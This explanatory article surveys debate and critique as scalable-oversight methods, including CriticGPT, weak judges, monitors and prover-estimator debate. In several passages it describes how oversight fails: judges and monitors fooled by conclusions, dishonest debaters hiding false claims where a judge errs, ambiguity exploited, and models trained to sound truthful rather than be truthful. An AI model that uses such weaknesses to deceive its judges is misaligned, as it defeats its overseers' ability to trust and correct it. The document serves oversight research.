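# Debate and critique as ways of checking AI justifications

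## What does it mean to check an AI's justification?

Debate and critique are two ways of using one AI system to check the work of another. In critique, a second model reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. In debate, two models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model and who decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and science questions.

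Debate and critique are both forms of *scalable oversight*, methods that let a weaker overseer supervise AI systems whose work it could not evaluate unaided. Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward highly rated ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

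### A report that its reader cannot verify

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI", based on an annual study of consumers around the world. Readers of such a report cannot rerun the study, but they can follow the citations. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text, did this and published the results in June 2026. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* counted 45 citations, of which five pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or invented details attached to a real source, and the last 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, according to the passage quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) cautions that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used or how much of the work it did.

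Forty bad citations do not make the report's conclusions false. They do take away much of the reader's reason for believing them.

Citations are easy to look up, but other justifications are harder to check. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that works alone in a sealed datacentre for 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Checking every step could take as much effort as redoing the work. Buhl and colleagues therefore say the oversight problem includes judging whether a system's justification is valid, as well as judging what the system does.

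### Truth, support and origin

A *justification* here means the reasons a model gives for an answer, as distinct from the answer and from whatever process produced it. A reader can ask three things:

- *Truth*: is the answer true?
- *Support*: do the stated reasons support it?
- *Origin*: did those reasons produce it?

In ordinary research reports, a claim can be true even when its citation doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, which other sources support, but the web page it cited had never existed. In *CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, the grader judges separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The grader may not use other sources to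 make up for a bad citation.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, describes students who work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and "it's negative", so the answer is −3. The answer is correct, and the students did reach it by this rule, but the rule doesn't support it, because the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. When a model has memorised the solution to a problem and then writes out a valid derivation, the derivation supports the correct answer but played no part in producing it.

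*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models reach the right answer with faulty reasoning. Three frontier models each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions, and the researchers labelled each of the 237 solutions for its final answer and its first false step. They found that 130 were right throughout, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained an error. Most of the 24 errors did not undermine the argument, because the model repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the result was not sensitive to them. In two solutions, the argument for the answer failed outright. One of these was for a question about how a mute on the bridge changes a model of a violin, including whether a certain parameter goes up or down. The AI correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude falls.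 The parameter was actually a resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass.

Eight models then monitored the solutions for errors. When Yeadon and colleagues also gave them the correct final answer, the monitors flagged about 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. They did no better on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but an error in the reasoning (detection fell by 8 points, within sampling error). In another test, seven of the monitors read flawed solutions with a note giving the supposedly correct answer. They flagged 66 points fewer when the note listed the solution's own wrong conclusion than when it gave the true answer. A monitor can therefore seem good at checking reasoning while mostly comparing conclusions. These were ordinary mistakes that no model had tried to hide, so the size of the effect may not carry over to deliberate deception.

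The origin of an answer is harder to check, because a written explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, and close reading can't settle whether it does. Evidence on this matters most once training rewards models for persuading a judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set aside the question of origin and ask what a user can establish without seeing the model's internals. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a clash, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, however the model defends the schedule. The organiser still learns nothing about how the model drew up the schedule. Critique and debate have the same limitation, because they examine written arguments.

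### Who argues, who decides, and what the judge lacks

The *judge* is the human or weaker model that decides whether to accept an answer or argument. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong, or not wrong, with an answer or its reasoning, and the *critic* is the model that writes it.

In *consultancy*, a single model tries to convince a judge of an answer, and the judge can usually question it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, to isolate what an opponent adds.

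In *debate*, two models argue before the judge, usually with rewards set so that what helps one hurts the other. In the common form, each model defends one of two answers over a few rounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a variant called *proposer-critic debate*, in which one model gives and defends an answer and the other chooses whether to agree with it. Some researchers also call it "debate" when several models compare answers and vote, but those group discussions aim to improve the answer itself and are a separate subject.

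The judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways. With an *information gap*, the judge lacks evidence that the models can see. Michael and colleagues created one with science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verbatim quotations, which together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. With a *capability gap*, the judge sees the same material as the models but reasons less well about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds. It argues that experiments on hidden text are too narrow, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester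 and colleagues, 2026) uses no hidden evidence. Its debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and its judges were either people without expertise in the topics or models with lower benchmark scores.

A client reading a consultant's survey may lack both the raw responses and the training to judge whether the statistics are sound. These gaps need different remedies, because giving the client the responses closes the information gap but doesn't teach them statistics.

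*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the capability gap formally. Each participant has a capability κ, and its accuracy when working alone is *f*(κ), where *f* is an increasing function. The judge is weaker than both models when κ<sub>J</sub> < min(κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>). The definition is convenient because researchers can measure solo accuracy directly, but it puts solving and checking on a single scale. A debate has to bridge the gap in checking, which may differ from the gap in solving. A judge might be far worse than a debater at producing a proof and only slightly worse at spotting a bad step in one.

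### Advice and reward labels

A judge's verdict can serve two purposes. The judge may be a person making a decision, such as whether to rely on a report, with the critic or the debaters acting as advisers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, study a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The verdict can also be a *label* for training, where the model earns a reward only if the judge accepts its answer. Elasky and colleagues study this second use.

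A mistaken verdict can spoil a decision when it is used as advice, but when it is used as a training label it changes the model. Elasky and colleagues observe that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the model had earned. Many debate experiments score verdicts on the outputs of fixed models without training any models. Kenton and colleagues call their own results from such experiments a proxy, because the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training.

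### How to score a judge

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge who accepts every answer scores 70% accuracy but catches no errors. A judge who checks the answers, accepting 49 of the 70 right ones and rejecting 21 of the 30 wrong ones, also scores 70%.

These judges differ in their two error rates. *False acceptance* means accepting a wrong answer or a faulty justification, and *false rejection* means rejecting a right answer or a sound justification. For answers, the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

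| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 30% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

*Macro-F1* combines both kinds of error into one number. F1 for the verdict "right" is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right and recall is the share of right answers that are accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for the verdict "wrong". The judge who accepts everything gets 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so the macro-F1 is 0.41. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and accuracy would reward a judge for defaulting to one verdict.

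Rejecting almost everything is no better. One monitor in the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash, caught 97% of the flawed solutions, which would rank it first by errors caught. But it flagged 94.5% of all solutions and cleared only 8% of the sound ones. Yeadon and colleagues therefore use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed. This monitor scored 0.525, where chance is 0.5.

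These figures are averages over a test set, and a model that has learned a judge's weak spots could mislead it much more often than average. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for a guarantee that the judge will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses, and accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. This guarantee is only as reliable as the error rates assumed for the individual checks.

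Most debate experiments count a verdict as correct when the judge reaches the right answer, even if a bad argument led the judge to it. Their scores are therefore only an indirect measure of whether an argument supports its conclusion.

### Debate compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the *judge alone*, answering without help. If debate does not beat this baseline, listening to the debate did not make the judge more accurate. Where there is an information gap, Kenton and colleagues run this baseline both with and without the article. Debate should beat the judge without the article, and matching the judge with it would be strong evidence for debate. Carro and colleagues instead ask each judge for an opinion before the debate, and arrange for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

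In consultancy with an *assigned side*, the model must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert whose word alone is no evidence of which answer is right. The baseline is easy to beat because a judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%. Kenton and colleagues concede that debate's win over it is therefore weaker evidence.

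In *open consultancy* the model chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should prefer this baseline. If a model is trained to be as convincing as possible and can predict how convincing the best case for each answer would be, it will choose the correct answer whenever that answer has the more convincing case, even if it would rather mislead. Debate researchers replied that nothing guarantees the correct answer will have the more convincing case when a non-expert hears only one side. Such a judge might find an argument that √3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and only seeing the two argued against each other would show which is better. They also held that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the models may choose sides too.

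Whether the consultant chooses its side or is assigned one can reverse the result of a comparison with debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model chose the correct answer 84% of the time on questions without hidden text. A judge who always believed it would therefore score 84% in open consultancy and 50% with assigned sides, without checking anything. If debate brought the judge to 75%, it would beat consultancy with assigned sides by 25 points but trail open consultancy by 9. The judge who always believes the consultant also accepts all of its errors, so a comparison with open consultancy has to report false acceptance as well as accuracy.

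Elasky and colleagues order their baselines by how much the judge model sees. The judge first solves the problem alone, then sees a proposed answer, then the answer with the proposer's defence, and finally the critic's case as well. Comparing the last two steps isolates what the critic contributes.

All of these protocols face two regresses. Each reason a model gives is itself a claim, so it seems to need a further reason, which is an old problem in philosophy. Each checker, whether critic, debater or judge, can also be wrong, so it seems to need its own checker.

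## How can a written critique help a judge find errors?

A critic can be wrong, but a judge doesn't have to take its word. If the critic points to a specific flaw, the judge can check that part of the answer, which usually takes far less work than searching all of it for errors.

### From answer to critique to check

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code tested whether a file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code, objected that someone could get around the test by giving another folder a similar name. A reviewer can confirm this with one example, because "/safedir_old/notes.txt" starts with "/safedir" but is outside the folder. Without the critique, the reviewer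 would have to check every line for ways someone might abuse it.

The judge checks each flaw the critic reports and decides whether it is serious enough to reject the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *witness* for evidence of an error that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test and an internal contradiction. A verified witness proves that the answer is wrong. If the critics find no witness, the judge learns only that these critics found nothing with the effort they made.

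*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) relates the idea to complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. For problems in the class NP, a limited checker can quickly verify a solution even if finding one is hard. With a critic's help, the same checker can handle the harder problem of deciding whether there is an answer to which no valid critique exists. The checker still only has to recognise a valid critique. But this works only if the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists, and real critics often miss them.

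Marro and colleagues tested whether confirming an error is easier than avoiding one. Eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. When the model judges disagreed about a dispute, people with advanced degrees settled it. When the researchers replaced these people with GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight at answering, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But a ranking averages over many verdicts, so it can stay the same even if the weak judge gets some of the hardest disputes wrong.

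### When confirming a flaw is not quick

If an answer leaves something out, the critic has no faulty passage to quote. It can quote the missing fact from the source, but the judge must then decide whether the fact matters, and a judge who has less information than the critic may not be able to look the fact up.

Some errors are spread over many steps. An estimate might be rounded slightly upward thirty times, with no single step clearly wrong. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can also extend across many lines of a program, but they did not test such cases.

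Two judges can reasonably disagree about whether a critique describes a flaw when the task is a matter of taste. Saunders and colleagues say such tasks may have no answer that everyone would accept. They add that checking a critique can be as hard as checking the answer. For example, a critique of a plan to deal with climate change may depend on an economic forecast, which may itself depend on the effects of climate change.

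### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the first large study of critiques written by language models. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One story was about a quiet king who did every job himself, and ended by naming him "Minecraft Steve". A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting.

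The researchers trained the critic by imitation. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, and a model learned to produce similar summaries. Contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and a new model learned to write both summaries and critiques. Finally, contractors judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements.

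In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Half the time they also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with the critiques, compared with 54% without them.

People given written critiques might list more flaws simply because they accept bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had contractors write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The contractors who planted the flaws also judged the other flaws reported. They considered 71% of these reports valid when the person reporting had critiques and 73% when they didn't. Valid reports per summary rose from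 0.62 to 0.96 with critiques, which implies that invalid reports also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, and people could do the task without help in about ten minutes. The study therefore shows that critiques make a capable judge more thorough, but not that they help a judge who couldn't do the task at all.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities, measuring each by the quality of the answer it leads to:

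- *Generating*: the model writes one answer.
- *Discriminating*: the model writes two answers and picks the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw.
- *Critiquing*: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

Choosing between two answers, whether by discriminating or critiquing, generally beat taking a single answer. On summaries, discriminating also beat critiquing, by about the same margin for small and large models. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. Critiquing had an advantage in this comparison because a person (or, on the artificial tasks, a program) checked each critique.

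A model that is better at discriminating than critiquing can identify a poor answer without being able to show a person why it is poor. Saunders and colleagues warn that if people penalise only the flaws a critic can explain, training can favour answers whose flaws the critic cannot explain.

It is less clear that such a model has detected a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a careless contractor's writing style and mark the summary down without finding an error in it. Critics can also find flaws that a discriminator misses. McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

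In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activations as it solved mathematics problems. For one small model, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one about 95% of the time. The model's own confidence ratings were 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. After only the first step of a solution, the probe was right 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used the words of that step.

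The evidence doesn't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the model conceals what it knows. Their text classifier only weighs which words appear, so it can't follow an argument, and a competent critic might find errors that it misses. The probe gives a single score for the whole solution, which could show a judge which answers to examine closely but doesn't locate a flaw for the judge to confirm. When the researchers told the model to revise exactly those solutions that were wrong, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

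In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer while leaving the error in place in 55–78% of cases, and they openly corrected it in under 6%. They may have noticed the error and silently worked around it, or ignored the written reasoning and solved the problem again. In both cases, a judge could not tell from the correct answer that the reasoning contained an error.

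### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique computer code instead of summaries, and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They needed code with known errors, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the same program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred.

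The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of bugs. On *inserted* bugs, models caught substantially more than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On *natural* bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But this set contained only bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the natural bugs that people miss, where they most need a critic.

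CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabelled an answer after reading about an invented problem. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, their critiques contained fewer invented problems than those CriticGPT wrote alone. These critiques were also more comprehensive than those of people working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

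Finding more bugs and inventing more bugs went together. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

score + λ × (number of passages criticised),

where the score is a model's prediction of how much contractors would like the critique. A higher λ selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each one.

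These results measure the quality of critiques, and McAleese and colleagues assumed that better critiques lead to better verdicts. In one experiment they measured the verdicts directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running the code. Critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find such difficult pairs but only one critique per solution, and they suspect this imbalance explains the result. They also thought a single critique might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as debate, although in some later experiments one critique gave most of debate's benefit.

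### How often is a reported flaw real?

A judge who reads a critique wants to know how likely the reported flaw is to be real. This depends on three quantities: the share of answers that are faulty (*f*), the critic's hit rate (*h*), which is how often it reports the flaw in a faulty answer, and its false-alarm rate (*a*), which is how often it reports a flaw in a sound answer. Then

share of reported flaws that are real = *hf* / (*hf* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

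Suppose a critic reports flaws in 80% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones. If it reviews 1,000 answers, of which 300 are faulty, it reports 240 real flaws and raises 140 false alarms, so 63% of its reports are real. Now suppose the answering model improves until only 50 of the 1,000 answers are faulty. The same critic, with the same error rates, reports 40 real flaws and raises 190 false alarms. Only 17% of its reports are now real, because there are fewer real flaws to find.

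| Per 1,000 answers | 300 faulty, sensitive critic | 50 faulty, sensitive critic | 50 faulty, cautious critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 60% / 4% |
| Real flaws reported | 240 | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 140 | 190 | 38 |
| Flaws missed | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of reports that are real | 63% | 17% | 44% |

The judge can improve these odds by checking the critic's claims. In the middle column, a judge who confirms 90% of the real flaws and mistakenly confirms 10% of the false alarms is left with 36 real flaws and 19 false alarms, so 65% of the confirmed flaws are real. If the judge can't tell real flaws from invented ones, the share stays at 17%. The calculation slightly overstates the critic's accuracy, because it leaves out invented flaws in answers that are faulty for some other reason.

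Whether the cautious critic is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) value a reported bug by multiplying the chance that it is real by the loss that catching it prevents. They then subtract the effort of checking it, and the chance that it is false times the harm a false alarm does. Suppose each check takes 5 minutes, each false alarm wastes another 10, and each real flaw caught saves an hour. With 50 faulty answers, the sensitive critic loses about 11 hours overall and the cautious one saves 18. But if each caught flaw saves more than about four hours, the sensitive critic saves more time overall, because it catches ten more flaws.

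In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in published AI research, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They checked 316 reported errors from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the system caught 60% of 90 errors that they had inserted into their own papers. The 83% figure is high partly because there were many errors to find. The system reported at least one error in 99% of the 2,500 papers it read, and the 60 papers were ones in which it had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake.

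### Critics since 2025

AI code review has moved from experiments into everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues describe a successor to CriticGPT that can read a whole codebase and run programs, whereas earlier reviewers usually saw only the proposed change. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, though this is only a rough measure of usefulness because a programmer may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

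OpenAI made this reviewer cautious about flagging errors because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite for critics that supply rewards during training, which should catch as many errors as possible and tolerate false alarms. This fits Elasky and colleagues' point that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than withholding a reward from a right one.

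When critics assist people, the form of the help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini. On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. These results fit the idea that a critique helps by giving the judge something to check. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with people who had become better at fact-checking, the quotations no longer helped, and a version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

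A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from a mathematics competition criticised the work of one that solved 71.7%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%. The gain is small, equivalent to two more problems out of 60. The stronger model also made the revisions itself, so it may have been able to discard bad advice that would have misled a weaker judge.

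Creative writing and long research reports have no answer key, so researchers must decide what makes a critique of them good. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that an AI judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques improved the writing model's revisions little more than smaller critics' did. They then rewarded a critic only when it identified a real weakness, the writer followed its advice and that weakness improved. After this training, a critic with 8 billion parameters led to better writing than one with 120 billion that had not received it. AI judges supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the result depends on what those judges rate highly. The result is also about helping a writer revise a text, whereas a judge deciding whether to accept the text needs to know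 how serious its flaws are, including those the writer cannot fix.

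## How can a debate make a long argument checkable?

A critique helps only if the judge can check it, and some critiques are as hard to check as the answers they criticize. A reply defending the answer may contain a mistake of its own. In a debate, the debaters keep responding to each other, each time addressing one point from the previous statement. This narrows the disagreement until the judge can settle it directly.

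### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two models and a human judge:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is *zero-sum*: one model's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

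The judge might choose whichever model said "the most useful true thing". The models usually start from opposed answers, but they may agree, and neither has to defend a falsehood, although many later experiments do assign one debater the wrong answer. The two debaters can be copies of one network that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned Go. Once trained, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

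*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model, the coder, submits a large change to a program. Another, the reviewer, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a single step, in which the function calls a library (code written elsewhere), and says the library behaves differently. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented, which the judge can check by looking up the version.

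If the versions differ, the coder's defence of that step fails, and so does the case for the change. If they match, the judge learns only that this objection was mistaken. To accept the whole change, the judge must also believe that a capable reviewer would have raised a better objection if one existed.

Two rules keep the dispute narrow. A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points and needn't answer the rest. A debater who drops a point and switches to another loses. If the coder stops defending the library call and says another function catches the error, the reviewer wins. The second rule would be bad for people trying to learn from each other, but Irving and colleagues were interested in the end of training, when both models should be using their best argument from the start.

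### One path through a large tree

Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for five levels. The last level has 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 simple claims. To read the whole argument, a judge would have to read 111,110 subclaims, including those at the levels in between.

In a debate, the defender states the first ten subclaims, the opponent disputes one, and the defender supports that one with ten more. After five steps, the defender has stated 50 subclaims, and the judge inspects one of the 100,000 end points. The judge has to accept what they find there, such as a version number on a server, without further debate.

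If only one end point is false, a judge who inspects one at random finds it with probability 1/100,000. The random check on the conference schedule had the same weakness, since it exposed a clash with probability 1/*J*. A debate does better only because the opponent chooses where to look. If the opponent picks the faulty branch with probability 0.9 at each step, the dispute reaches the false claim 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of the time. With probability 0.99 per step, it gets there 95% of the time. An opponent who guesses at every step does no better than a random inspection.

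All ten subclaims can also be true without proving the main claim. The opponent therefore also has to be able to dispute the inference from the subclaims to the main claim, and the judge then checks that inference instead of an end point. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition. They are less sure about conclusions that depend on weighing many different kinds of evidence.

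### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that telling a lie in such a debate is harder than refuting one. If so, a model that lies should usually lose to a copy of itself, and training should push both copies towards telling the truth.

Debate relies on the idea that a lie needs further lies to support it. In an informal version of the game, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose the honest player points to a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the honest player can reveal a pixel there. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they did not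 run a formal test.

They treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others. It depends, first, on how well the models play. The theory describes *optimal play*, in which each debater makes the best possible move, and real models only approximate this. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest but admitted that they had no solid argument for it. Training could also repeat a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

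The debaters must also be very capable and about equally strong. A debater who can't find a flaw can't show it to the judge, and if neither debater can find it, the method has a more fundamental problem.

Finally, the judge has to be right about simple claims. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debate may end on a true premise that both models accept but the judge thinks is false. Even a low error rate can be dangerous, because a dishonest debater decides how to break up its claim and can put the false part where the judge would miss it. If the judge would be wrong about 1% of the 100,000 end points, a false claim could pass in 1,000 places.

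A judge can sometimes check the final claim in a debate without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still check the logic. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, since a debater might make a statement that only looks logical.

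### Why a limited judge can reach PSPACE

To see how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that never makes a mistake, and assumed that the debaters play perfectly. The program runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>.

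Without help, this judge can answer only questions that it can work out for itself, the class called P. As with critiques, one model that shows it a solution lets it settle questions in NP, and a second model that objects lets it settle whether some proposal survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer. With *H* for the judge, *q* for the question and *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on for the statements, the first debater wins under perfect play exactly when

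∃*x*<sub>0</sub> ∀*x*<sub>1</sub> ∃*x*<sub>2</sub> … *H*(*q*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is an answer, and so on, until the judge accepts. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves.

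Counting prime numbers shows how the judge avoids the long computation. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, and Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
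|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven splits, Alice is committed to saying that 99 is prime. The judge has checked seven additions and now needs to notice that 99 is 9 × 11. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the range contains about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, but 100 splits are enough to reach a single one. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states what the system looks like halfway through, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until the disagreement is about a single step.

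Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the 100-digit game, the judge's work is easy, but Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and no real model could work that out by testing 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck, provided that the judge is reliable and the debaters are strong enough.

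### Cross-examination

Splitting a claim works only if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout. Suppose the coder says a function "handles" expired logins. If the reviewer shows that the function lets an expired login through without an error, the coder can say "handles" meant only that the function doesn't crash. If the reviewer objects that later code relies on an error, the coder can say "handles" meant raising one. Each defence sounds reasonable by itself, and the judge may never see the two side by side.

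The first debate experiment measured how much a liar gains by not having to commit to a false answer. The debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels in all, which they could not fake. The judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% when the liar could wait and benefit from any wrong guess by the judge. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

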